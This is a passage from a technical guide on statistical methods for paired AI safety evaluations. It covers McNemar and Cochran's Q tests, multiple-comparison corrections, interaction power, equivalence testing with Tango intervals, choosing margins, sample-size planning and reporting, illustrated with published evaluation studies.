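His main analysis was a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by test case. It combined all the models and benchmarks and applied the Holm correction to only three comparisons, one for each scaffold. Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both of these drops were statistically significant but small enough to meet the study's equivalence margin.

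The average for map-reduce describes few of the cells behind it.

| Results included | Change in safety score under map-reduce |
|---|---|
| All models, all benchmarks | −7.3 points |
| All models, TruthfulQA | −19.3 points |
| All models, sycophancy | +0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | −16.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick, sycophancy | +18.8 points |

Map-reduce had very large effects on sycophancy in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, in opposite directions, but a reader who saw only the pooled +0.4 points would conclude that it made no difference. Gringras picked out these two models after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap between them, but chance can't explain much of it. Even if half of the verdicts had changed, each effect would be more than five standard errors from zero.

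The pooled figure also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Each counts roughly in proportion to its number of cases, so TruthfulQA, the largest, contributes most of the drop. Based on the published results, weighting the four benchmarks equally would reduce the drop from 7.3 points to about five. Gringras says that readers should treat the pooled score as a summary index, since "safe" means something different on each benchmark.

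Some of the loss probably came from the test format. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the workers usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras restored the options in a follow-up with 200 cases from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. The measured loss can therefore be correct for these benchmarks but a poor guide to how a scaffold changes a model's conduct.

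Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration they plan to use. That is right for a company about to deploy one model in one scaffold, because its primary contrast is a single cell. Someone deciding whether map-reduce is risky in general needs the average across cells and a measure of how much they vary.

#### How small a change one cell could detect

Gringras planned for 500 cases per cell and a safety rate of 90%. A formula for two separate groups gave him an MDE of about 5.8 points for one model, scaffold and benchmark. But each case appears under both conditions, so the paired formula applies. If 5% of verdicts change,

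MDE ≈ 2.8√(0.05/500) = 2.8 points,

less than half the planned figure. Gringras describes 5.8 points as relatively pessimistic, which is true as long as fewer than about 21% of verdicts change. The sycophancy cells may have come close to that limit. A net change of 18.8 points requires at least 18.8% of verdicts to change, so the MDE for Llama 4 on sycophancy was at least 5.4 points. The observed effect was still more than three times that size.

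### Why an interaction needs more data

An interaction is a difference between two differences. For Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, it is the effect of map-reduce on one model minus its effect on the other. Unless the effect reverses as obviously as it does here, detecting an interaction usually takes far more data than detecting the average effect.

Suppose an evaluator divides N pairs equally between two models. Each model's difference then comes from N/2 pairs and has a variance of about 2ψ/N. The average effect, or main effect, is half the sum of the two differences. The interaction is one difference minus the other. If the two estimates are independent,

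variance of the main effect = ¼(2ψ/N + 2ψ/N) = ψ/N

variance of the interaction = 2ψ/N + 2ψ/N = 4ψ/N.

The required sample is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times as many pairs because its variance is 4 times as large, and an interaction half as large needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many. In the table, ψ = 2% and the average loss of safety is one point, which takes 1,570 pairs to detect.

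| Loss in each model | Interaction | Pairs needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 0.75 points | 0.5 points | 25,120 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 points | 1 point | 6,280 |
| 2 points and none | 2 points | 1,570 |

The last row shows that an evaluation large enough to detect the average loss can also detect that the whole loss occurred in one model. Complete reversals are even easier to detect. For sycophancy under map-reduce, for example, the pooled effect was close to zero, but the gap between the two models was 35.6 points.

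Using the same prompts for both models makes the difference between the models easier to estimate, but it makes the pooled effect harder to estimate. If a prompt's changes in the two models have a correlation of ρ, the factor of 4 becomes 4(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 2.7 when ρ = 0.2.

An evaluator should test an interaction directly instead of comparing which cells reached significance. The *Qistas* team plans to test whether unequal refusals are worse in Iraqi Arabic than in standard Arabic. For each template, they will subtract the difference in refusals in standard Arabic from that in Iraqi Arabic, then test the result by flipping the signs of whole templates. Only 40% to 50% of templates will exist in both forms, so this test will probably detect only a very large interaction. Gringras tested interactions with regression and found strong evidence that the effects of scaffolds varied between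 models (p < 10⁻⁹⁴) and between benchmarks (p < 10⁻¹⁹⁵).

An interaction can also appear on one scale but not on another. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 for two models, so that one goes from 99% to 98.4% and the other from 90% to 84.5%. The drop is 0.6 percentage points for the first model and 5.5 for the second, but the effects are identical in log-odds. Percentage points are usually the better scale for a safety decision because they give the number of additional unsafe responses. A reversal such as the one for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 appears on either scale.

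### Testing single cells anyway

Some evaluators must reach a verdict on every cell, for instance because a separate team is responsible for each language. They can still avoid some of the power loss that a plain Bonferroni correction causes.

#### Cochran's Q as a first gate

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions on the same prompts. It suits an evaluator who wants to compare, say, three system prompts on one model. Let C_j be the number of unsafe responses under condition j, R_i the number of conditions that produced an unsafe response to prompt i, N the total number of unsafe responses, and k the number of conditions. Then

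Q = (k − 1)(kΣC_j² − N²) / (kN − ΣR_i²).

If all the conditions are equally safe and there are many prompts, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Prompts with the same verdict under every condition do not affect Q. With two conditions, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

Suppose three system prompts produce 8, 10 and 22 unsafe responses among the 30 prompts whose verdicts aren't all the same. Twenty of these prompts have one unsafe response and ten have two. Cochran's Q is 2 × (3 × 648 − 1,600)/(120 − 60) = 11.5 and p = 0.003, so the three system prompts are probably not equally safe. The evaluator can then compare them two at a time with McNemar's test.

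With exactly three conditions, the pairwise tests need no further correction after a significant Q. If any two of the three pairwise null hypotheses are true, all three conditions are equally safe, and requiring a significant Q first already limits false alarms in that case. With four or more conditions, the pairwise tests still need the Holm correction, because one very unsafe system prompt could make Q significant and the evaluator would then be running uncorrected tests on all the others.

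Cochran's Q doesn't fit an evaluation that compares the same two conditions in 24 different cells. The pooled sign-flip test can serve as the gatekeeping test instead, but it will miss effects that cancel out across cells.

#### Leaving out tests that cannot reject

Tarone (1990) showed how to leave tests that cannot reach significance out of the correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value a cell can produce is 2^(1−d), where d is the number of verdicts that changed, regardless of direction. The evaluator finds the smallest whole number K for which at most K cells could reach a p-value of α/K, then tests only those cells, using α/K as the threshold.

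Suppose 19 of 24 cells have five or fewer changed verdicts, and the other five have 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Tarone's method uses the threshold 0.05/K, where K is the smallest whole number such that at most K cells could reach that threshold. Five cells could reach 0.05, so K = 1 fails. Three could reach 0.025, so K = 2 fails as well. The same three could reach 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so K = 3 works. Each of these three cells is significant if all its changes go the same way. Under a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, no cell could be significant.

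*Multiple McNemar Tests* (Westfall, Troendle and Pennello, 2010) adjusts an observed p-value using the full set of p-values possible in each cell. The method calculates each cell's probability of producing a p-value at least as small as the observed one if the cell had no true difference, then adds these probabilities across all cells. The table shows this adjustment for the cell with nine changes.

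| Split | Exact p | Bonferroni | Tarone, α = 5% | Westfall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 0.0039 | 0.094 | significant | 0.0039 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 0.94 | not significant | 0.125 |

No other cell could have produced a p-value as small as that of the 9-to-0 split, so the adjustment adds nothing to it. Like Holm's method, the full procedure then drops the most significant cell and repeats the calculation for the next one. It keeps the family-wise error rate below α even when the cells share prompts, and the paper describes a bootstrap version that uses the correlation between cells.

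For an evaluation with many sparse cells, either method is clearly better than ordinary Holm, but the gain shrinks as the number of changes per cell grows.

### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians think that corrections for multiple comparisons do more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that routine adjustment rests on the assumption that chance is the default explanation for everything, and that it reduces false alarms only by missing more real effects. This is a serious objection in safety testing, where a missed problem may reach users. There is also no neutral way to decide which cells should be corrected together as a family.

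Luettgau and colleagues reject correction for a different reason, which is that a hierarchical model estimates all the effects at once. The protection against false alarms comes from the model pulling each cell's estimate towards the average. A regression that estimated all the effects together without this pull would raise just as many false alarms as separate tests. In the earlier example with τ = 1 point, if the mean effect were zero, a cell's estimate would have to be 3.6 standard errors from zero before its adjusted interval excluded zero, compared with 3.1 under a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests. But this protection depends on τ and the prior, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

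Correcting for multiple tests is most justified when one significant cell is enough to support a claim. An evaluator who runs 24 tests and reports that a model is less safe in Telugu had 24 chances to report something similar, and readers can't allow for this if they see only the significant cell. Gringras and *Qistas* both use the Holm correction for their main hypotheses. Gringras controls the false discovery rate, a weaker standard, when marking significant results in single cells.

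The two sides disagree less once the evaluator states what each result is for. A claim that a new condition is unsafe "in at least one language" needs a correction across all the languages. If the Korean team will act only on the Korean result, that test can reasonably go uncorrected, although a company with 24 such teams should expect about one false alarm per release when nothing has changed. Intervals that only describe the cells don't need adjusting if the report gives the number of cells and shows them all.

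## Planning for a claim that nothing changed

Developers often run a safety evaluation to show that a change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper or rewriting a system prompt, has not made the model less safe. McNemar's test can't show this, because a non-significant result may mean either that the two conditions are equally safe or that the evaluation was too small to detect a difference. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against reading such a result as evidence that two methods are equivalent. On that reading, any evaluation with five or fewer changed verdicts would count as evidence of equal safety, because the test can't reach significance with so few.

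*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether storing a model's weights at lower precision makes it refuse more harmless requests. With 250 prompts per model, no change at 8-bit precision was significant, and the largest was 3.6 percentage points, or nine prompts. If a symmetric 95% interval around 3.6 points includes zero, it also includes 7.2 points, so the non-significant result does not rule out a substantial change.

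### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as a margin Δ, and requires the data to disprove it. The evaluator chooses Δ in advance as the largest difference that would still count as no meaningful change. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST):

1. Fix Δ and α before running the evaluation.
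2. Test the hypothesis that the new condition is less safe by Δ or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that the new condition is safer by Δ or more.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject at level α. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two.

The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. The new condition can't be both Δ less safe and Δ safer, so at most one null hypothesis is true, and the procedure rejects it with probability at most α.

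A confidence interval gives the same result. With α = 5%, both tests reject exactly when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end. An orthodontic trial, *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, reports both forms and notes that they are mathematically equivalent. Krishnamachari's recipe uses a stricter 95% interval, which cuts the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 2.5%.

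A non-inferiority test uses only step 2, which checks whether the new condition is worse by less than Δ. A large improvement doesn't count against it. If δ is the loss of safety, the upper end of its interval must be below Δ. Some papers record a loss as a negative change, in which case the whole interval must lie above −Δ. Non-inferiority tests suit most release decisions and equivalence tests suit comparisons between languages, for the same reasons that one-sided tests suit the first and two-sided tests suit the second.

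Under either test, a small evaluation can no longer pass by being small. It produces a wide interval, which won't fit inside the margin.

### An interval for few changed verdicts

The textbook interval, the observed difference plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unreliable when few verdicts change. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that it misses the true value too often and can extend beyond the possible range. The interval based on the exact test also performed poorly and could be effectively one-sided.

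A better choice comes from Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*. His method tests every possible value of δ against the data and keeps those that the test doesn't reject. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a working formula:

T(δ) = (b − c − nδ) / √(n[2p + δ(1 − δ)]).

Here b counts the changes from safe to unsafe, c counts the reverse, and p is the estimated probability of a change from unsafe to safe if the true loss were δ:

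p = (√(B² − 4AC) − B) / 2A,

with A = 2n, B = (2n − b + c)δ − b − c, and C = −cδ(1 − δ). The 90% interval contains every δ for which T is between −1.645 and 1.645. At δ = 0 the formula reduces to (b − c)/√(b + c), the usual McNemar statistic.

| Changes (safe to unsafe, unsafe to safe) | Prompts | Textbook 90% interval for the loss | Tango's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 1,000 | 0.27 to 1.73 points | 0.28 to 1.83 points |
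| 5 and 0 | 1,000 | 0.13 to 0.87 points | 0.23 to 1.02 points |
| 0 and 0 | 300 | 0 to 0 points | −0.89 to 0.89 points |

With a margin of one point, the second row passes under the textbook interval but narrowly fails under Tango's. Tango's result is correct here because, if the true loss were one point and every change went from safe to unsafe, five or fewer changes would still occur about 6.7% of the time, which is above the test's 5% limit.

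In the first row, which is the running example, the loss is statistically significant, yet its 90% interval lies inside a margin of two points. Tango's 95% interval, from 0.14 to 2.02 points, extends slightly past that margin, so the plan has to specify which interval to use.

*SafeStart* (2026) applies the method to safety data. It studies models that activate only some of their component networks for each token, and measures how activating fewer of them to save computing affects refusals. For each change, it reports the exact McNemar test and Tango's 95% interval.

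### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Suppose the two conditions really are equally safe. The estimated difference then varies around zero with a standard error of √(ψ/n), and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side. For an 80% chance that the whole interval fits inside the margin, the estimate may fall outside the acceptable range 10% of the time in each direction, which adds 1.28 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.93 standard errors gives

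n ≈ 8.6ψ / Δ².

For ψ = 2% and Δ = 1 point, n is about 1,700. Detecting a one-point difference takes 1,570 prompts, so a prompt set large enough for that is nearly large enough for this test. A non-inferiority test uses only one end of the confidence interval, which lowers the multiplier to 6.2 and n to about 1,240.

These are approximations. Tango's method calculates the variance as if the loss were equal to Δ, which makes its interval slightly wider. In this example it has about 73% power with 1,700 prompts and needs about 1,900 to reach 80%. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a test by Nam as the standard basis for sample-size calculations of this kind. Nam's test uses the same statistic as Tango's interval, so the two always agree.

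The assumption that the true difference is zero matters much more. If the new condition is slightly less safe, the estimate is closer to one end of the margin, and the number of prompts needed rises quickly.

| True loss | Prompts for equivalence within 1 point | Prompts for non-inferiority within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 1,240 |
| 0.25 points | 2,230 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 points | 4,950 | 4,950 |
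| 1 point or more | not achievable | not achievable |

A developer who expects a small loss and considers it acceptable should assume that loss when planning the evaluation. Otherwise it will probably fail to support a true claim.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that their own design fell short in this way. They proposed an experiment, which nobody has run, to test whether an AI agent's earlier mistakes cause its later failures. It would restart the agent from the same saved state with different versions of its history, partly to test whether another agent's mistakes, or invented ones, lower the success rate as much as the agent's own, within a margin of five points.

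The main part of the design had 288 saved states, each run three times. After allowing for related tasks, these runs were counted as 400 to 550 effective pairs, which gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of eight to ten points. An earlier draft had wrongly put the MDE at four to five points. The five-point margins would need an estimated 1,500 effective pairs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's figure assumes success rates near 50% and no correlation between the paired outcomes, so the two outcomes would differ in about half of the pairs. The figure matches the formula for detecting a five-point difference, whereas the equivalence formula gives about 1,700 pairs. If the outcomes differed in only 10% of pairs, about 340 pairs would be enough. They therefore recommend a pilot to measure the correlation.

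### When no verdict changes at all

Frequent agreement makes a claim of no change easier to support, even though it makes differences hard to detect. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent prompts and no verdict changes. If ψ, the true rate of changed verdicts, were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The one-sided 95% upper limit for ψ is therefore about 1%. The difference can't exceed ψ in either direction, so the same limit bounds it at about one percentage point.

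The limit after n prompts with no changes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Getting the limit down to half a point takes about 600 unchanged prompts, and a tenth of a point takes about 3,000. The 300 election prompts on which Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 100% are therefore too few to exclude a loss of half a point. Tango's interval for 300 prompts is slightly narrower, at 0.89 points, but the exact limit is safer when there are no changes to estimate from.

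An evaluator can't count on seeing no changes. With 300 prompts, the chance of seeing none is 74% if ψ is 0.1%, 22% if ψ is 0.5%, and 0.2% if ψ is 2%. The plan should therefore name Tango's interval as the method to use if some verdicts change.

The bootstrap fails when no verdict changes, because resampling unchanged verdicts produces only unchanged verdicts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem when they checked whether restored copies of an agent's environment behaved like the original run. In several comparisons none of the 24 states diverged, so the bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0%. They pointed out that the upper limit of an exact two-sided 95% interval would be 14%, and that even this assumes a random sample, which their 24 states were not.

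#### Agreement that proves too little

A run of unchanged verdicts can look more informative than it is when prompts come from the same source. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on bad advice while blocking part of its internal activity, and found no misaligned answers among 2,100. Those answers came from 83 groups of prompts, and Nadaf treats the group as the unit of analysis. Treating every answer as independent would give an upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of misaligned answers. Counting groups instead gives an upper limit of 3.5% on the share of such groups that would produce any misaligned answer in the same number of attempts.

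If a prompt set contains only requests that every current model refuses, almost any two models will pass an equivalence test on it. The conclusion is correct for those prompts but is weak evidence about harder ones. An evaluator can check the set by including a condition known to be less safe, such as an older model, and confirming that the evaluation detects the drop in safety.

Random grading errors also make equivalence easier to declare, because they shrink the measured difference. They make a test for a difference less likely to find one, but an equivalence test more likely to pass when it shouldn't. If the grader misses half of all unsafe responses under both conditions, a true loss of 1.5 points appears as 0.75 points, and a large enough evaluation will usually show a loss within a one-point margin. Human checks of responses the grader labeled safe are therefore especially important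 for an equivalence claim.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the decision the evaluation will inform. For a system that receives a million harmful requests a month, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 more unsafe responses a month.

Margins borrowed from other work may be unsuitable. *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* compared two ways of identifying diabetes in health records and used a recommended margin of 2.5 points for rates below 10%. For a model that gives unsafe responses to 1% of harmful prompts, the same margin would allow the rate to reach 3.5%.

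Krishnamachari suggests tying the margin to something concrete, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor. The noise floor is the weakest of these for a safety evaluation. When *SafeStart* reran its unmodified models on 472 harmful requests in a different order, the net change was as much as 2.75 points, or 13 requests. Setting the margin at 2.75 points would base it on measurement instability rather than on how much additional harm is acceptable.

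#### When the failure rate is already low

A fixed margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase in the failure rate as a system gets safer. If the current model fails on 1% of prompts, a one-point margin allows the rate to double. Evaluators can instead limit the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one, for instance by requiring it to be less than 1.5.

If both conditions have the same failure rate p, the number of prompts needed to show that the ratio is below r is approximately

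n ≈ 6.2ψ / (p × ln r)²,

for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The table assumes that half of each condition's failures fall on the same prompts, which makes ψ equal to p.

| Current failure rate | Highest rate within a 1-point margin | Highest rate within a ratio of 1.5 | Prompts to show a ratio below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 380 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.15% | 38,000 |

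The ratio test needs ten times as many prompts for each tenfold fall in the failure rate, because it requires a similar number of failures and they become rarer. *Tests for Equivalence Based on Proportion Ratio in Categorical Paired-Sample Data* recommends considering the ratio when the underlying proportions vary substantially between categories. This applies to a safety evaluation with a 10% failure rate on medical questions and 0.1% on weapons questions, where no single margin in percentage points would suit both.

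The ratio is a poor measure when failures are so rare that even doubling them would be harmless, and it can't be calculated if the current model has no failures. For severe harms, a developer can require the new condition to meet both limits. If the developer can't run 38,000 prompts, the evaluation can't exclude a 50% increase in harm.

### Significant and equivalent at once

Gringras registered an equivalence margin of two percentage points before collecting data to compare three scaffolds with direct requests. He used 90% bootstrap intervals, keeping each test case's results together when resampling. Adding the equivalence test to the significance test separates results that the significance test alone would group together.

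| Comparison with direct requests | Change in safety score | Significant after Holm correction | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 points | yes | yes |
| Multi-agent, all benchmarks | −0.8 points | yes | yes |
| Map-reduce, all benchmarks | −7.3 points | yes | no |
| Multi-agent, sycophancy | +2.1 points | yes | no |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.4 points | no | no |

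The 90% intervals for the first two rows are −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28. Both exclude zero, so the losses are probably real, and both lie inside the margin, so the losses are smaller than the one Gringras had decided to treat as negligible. The last row is inconclusive because its interval is too wide to fit inside the margin, even though its estimate is the closest to zero in the table.

Only four of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks met the margin: ReAct on social bias, common misconceptions and sycophancy, and the multi-agent scaffold on refusing the right requests. The other eight include both clear changes and inconclusive results, so it would be wrong to count all eight as harmful.

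Equivalence in results pooled across models doesn't mean that every model's results were equivalent. Under the multi-agent scaffold, the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each fell by 3.9 points, while Llama 4's rose by 3.8. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* has a more extreme case. At 4-bit precision, the average rate of needless refusals rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but one small model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

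A developer who wants to claim that no model changed must show equivalence for each model. Because every test has to pass, α needs no correction, but each test needs high power. If 24 independent cells each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 0.5%. With ψ = 2% and a one-point margin, raising the chance that all 24 pass to 80% requires about 3,600 prompts per cell.

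Gringras's two-point margin also suits his benchmarks better than it would suit a set of plainly harmful requests. About 24% of the direct responses counted as unsafe, so a two-point rise would increase that share by about a twelfth. On a set where 1% of responses are unsafe, the rate could triple and still be within the margin.

### Margins set in advance and bounds read off afterwards

Once an evaluation is finished, an evaluator can always find the smallest margin that contains the interval and exclude any larger difference. Zhang and Yang report this margin for the null results in their study of automated graders, and call it an exclusion bound. They don't claim equivalence, because they derived the bound from the data instead of deciding in advance which effects would be too small to matter.

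In one experiment, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of a grader the same facts about each research proposal, to see whether this would bring their scores closer together. The gap narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the 90% interval excluded effects of 0.143 or more. In another experiment, a replication with 33 proposals, the interval excluded only effects of 0.427 or more. Zhang and Yang call that result inconclusive, since an effect of 0.4 standard deviations could easily matter.

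An exclusion bound is useful because readers can compare it with their own margin. It misleads when the evaluator presents it as the margin the study set out to test, because even a very small evaluation would then "demonstrate equivalence" within some margin. Trying several margins carries the same risk. *Comparing Prevalence Estimates From Population-Based Surveys to Inform Surveillance* chose a main margin of five points based on earlier work and expert advice, and also tested 2.5 and 7.5 points. That is a reasonable check as long as the conclusion rests on the main margin.

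Zhang and Yang add that their bounds don't rule out small effects that build up as a process repeats. Similarly, if a developer compares each model release only with the one before it, several losses inside the margin can add up to one well outside it. Also comparing each release with one fixed older model would reveal the accumulated loss.

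## A complete plan with numbers, and how to read a finished report

A developer has written a new system prompt and wants to know whether it makes their models refuse fewer harmful requests. The developer runs four models in six languages, which makes 24 cells, and would hold back the new prompt if the refusal rate fell by an average of one percentage point.

The plan begins with a pilot of 50 requests, translated into all six languages and sent to all four models under both system prompts. Of the 1,200 pairs of verdicts, 36 are discordant, so the estimate of ψ is 3%. The developer then scores each request by its net change across the 24 cells, and the squares of the 50 scores add up to 202. If the cells were unrelated, that sum would be close to 36, the number of changes. The ratio, 202/36 = 5.6, is the design effect. It corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of 0.2, since 1 + 23 × 0.2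 = 5.6.

Neither estimate shows which system prompt did better, so the developer can calculate both without spoiling the test. But both are rough, because the 36 changes came from only a few requests. A true ψ of 1% or 6% would not be very surprising.

### Three sample sizes for the same loss

The table gives the sample size needed to detect a one-point loss with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, using Connor's formula. Each pair requires two responses.

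| Design | ψ = 1% | ψ = 3% | ψ = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled test, a different prompt for every pair | 780 prompts, 1,600 responses | 2,350 prompts, 4,700 responses | 4,710 prompts, 9,400 responses |
| Bonferroni-corrected test in every cell | 1,530 prompts per cell, 74,000 responses | 4,600 prompts per cell, 221,000 responses | 9,210 prompts per cell, 442,000 responses |
| One pooled test, the same prompts in all 24 cells | 180 prompts, 8,800 responses | 550 prompts, 26,000 responses | 1,100 prompts, 53,000 responses |

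The ψ = 1% column is the most favourable case possible, because a one-point loss then requires every change to be towards compliance.

The figure of 2,350 pairs assumes that the pairs are independent, so it is correct only if no two of them share a request. Each of the 24 cells would then need about 98 requests that appear in no other cell. Reusing one set of 98 requests in every cell would also give about 2,350 pairs, but if pairs that share a request had a correlation of 0.2, McNemar's test on the totals would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time.

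Testing every cell requires about eight times as many responses as the third design, but it gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss in any particular cell. If the loss is one point everywhere, the developer would detect it in about 19 of the 24 cells with the Bonferroni correction and about 22 with Holm. Collecting that many responses makes sense only if the developer would act on single cells, for instance by releasing the new system prompt in only some languages.

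The third design needs the fewest requests, which helps if experts have to write them. It also leaves 550 prompts in each cell for describing that cell's results. At ψ = 3%, a cell would have 16 or 17 discordant pairs and an MDE of 2.1 points, or 2.9 points at the strictest Holm threshold. The largest possible difference in a cell at that discordance rate is three points, so the cells can't support separate conclusions.

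A compromise is to use each request in only one language but on all four models. If the correlation between models is also 0.2, the design effect falls to 1.6, and about 940 requests and 7,500 responses are enough. The developer in this example prefers to compare languages on identical requests, so it chooses the third design.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Simulation can expose mistakes in a formula or in the way an evaluator applied it. *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who tells students and colleagues never to collect data before simulating the study. The code below generates results with the assumed ψ, loss and correlation, runs the planned test on them, and counts how often it rejects the null hypothesis.

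```
power(n, cells, psi, delta, rho, alpha):
    up   = (psi + delta) / 2       # refused to complied
    down = (psi - delta) / 2       # complied to refused
    repeat 10,000 times:
        for each of the n prompts:
            shared = +1 with probability up,
                     -1 with probability down, otherwise 0
            score = 0
            for each cell:
                with probability sqrt(rho), add shared to score
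                otherwise, add a fresh draw made the same way
        run the planned test on the n scores
        count a rejection if p <= alpha
    return rejections / 10,000
```

Two cells both copy the shared draw with probability √ρ × √ρ = ρ, which produces the intended correlation. The planned test is mid-p McNemar with one cell and the sign-flip test on the prompt scores with 24 cells.

| Design | Settings (n, cells, ψ, δ, ρ, α) | Power that a run should return |
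|---|---|---|
| Pooled, different prompts | 2,350, 1, 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.05 | about 80% |
| Test in every cell | 4,600, 1, 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.05/24 | about 80% |
| Pooled, same prompts | 550, 24, 0.03, 0.01, 0.2, 0.05 | slightly over 80% |

The last column comes from direct calculation. With 10,000 repetitions, chance moves the simulated power by about 0.4 percentage points, so a result of 70% would suggest an error in the plan or the code. Replacing mid-p with the exact test should lower the first two figures to about 77%. The evaluator should also run the code with δ = 0 and expect a rejection rate of about 5% or less in the pooled designs.

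The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates power with a formula for two proportions or by simulation. The simulation can use the same question difficulty for both models, which suits a single paired comparison. A plan with 24 related cells needs code like the example above.

### What to fix before the run

The developer should write down these decisions, with a date, before generating any of the responses that the final test will use:

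- The primary contrast is the change in refusal rate averaged equally over the 24 cells. A two-sided sign-flip test on the 550 prompt scores decides it at the 5% level.
- The smallest loss that matters is one point.
- The 24 cell comparisons form a secondary family with its own Holm correction.
- The model versions, temperature, translations and grader stay the same throughout, and requests for both conditions run in random order.
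- Reviewers who don't know the condition relabel every pair in which the grader flagged a response. The plan also specifies what happens to missing and cut-off responses.
- After 250 prompts, software prints the number of changes and the sum of squared scores without their directions. The developer uses them to reset the total, up to a maximum of 1,100 prompts.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* shows why the family of tests belongs on this list. Two results of interest stayed significant after correction over all 40 comparisons, and a third did so only when the correction covered just the 28 planned in advance. The paper also gives times for the amendment that fixed the planned comparisons and for the first pilot record under one of its conditions. The pilot record came about three hours later, so a reader can check that those pilot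 results did not shape the amendment.

Garg and colleagues, who also studied four models and six languages, list a separate Holm family for each kind of question. For example, one family covers the effect of the notes in each of the four models, and another covers 20 comparisons of an Indic language with English. *Biases in the Blind Spot* corrects for every attribute that entered statistical testing, including those the pipeline later dropped. Leaving out the dropped attributes would make the remaining results look stronger than they are.

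Researchers who correct for multiple comparisons within each family of tests must still choose which family will support the main claim. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* controls the overall error rate only in its primary family, and says so.

### What to publish afterwards

Suppose the run keeps to 550 prompts and produces 410 changed verdicts. The main entry in the report might look like this.

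| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts and pairs | 550 prompts, 13,200 pairs |
| b and c (refused to complied, complied to refused) | 285 and 125 |
| Discordance rate ψ | 3.1% |
| Loss of refusals, with 95% interval | 1.2 points (0.5 to 1.9) |
| p-value, sign-flip test | 0.001 |
| Sum of squared prompt scores | 2,300 (design effect 5.6) |
| MDE for the primary contrast | 1.0 point |
| Family | one primary test |

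The report should give the same counts and intervals for all 24 cells, with the raw and Holm-adjusted p-values and the MDE at both thresholds.

The report should also include the verdicts for each prompt. A reader who had only b = 285, c = 125 and n = 13,200 would treat the pairs as independent and calculate an interval from 0.9 to 1.5 points, less than half the correct width. A table with one row per prompt and one column for each combination of cell and condition lets anyone repeat the analysis or group the prompts differently. If the requests are too dangerous to release, the developer can still publish the verdicts, labeling each request with a code number and its harm category.

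Kotawala's checklist for leaderboards includes the observed gap, the test, the number of prompts, the MDE, the correction for multiple tests and the matrix of item-level results. A safety evaluation should also list b and c on their own line.

Publishing the MDE at the corrected threshold helps readers see which secondary effects the study could have detected. *Plausible but Not Valid* does this for its survey comparisons, giving an MDE of 0.28 standard deviations before correction and 0.50 after for one group of tests. Changing a simulated respondent's education had an effect of 0.59, above both figures. Changing gender had an effect of 0.12, below both, and the paper treats it only as a hint of direction.

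*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) is a useful model for reporting an inconclusive result. It declared ten points a meaningful effect in advance, and it reports raw and adjusted exact p-values side by side. The adjusted interval for each of the four comparisons includes zero, plus ten and minus ten, so the paper concludes that the data do not resolve the question. In one comparison, a bootstrap interval excluded zero although the raw exact p-value was 0.0625, so a reader who saw only that interval would have counted the difference as a finding.

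### Judging someone else's report from b, c and n

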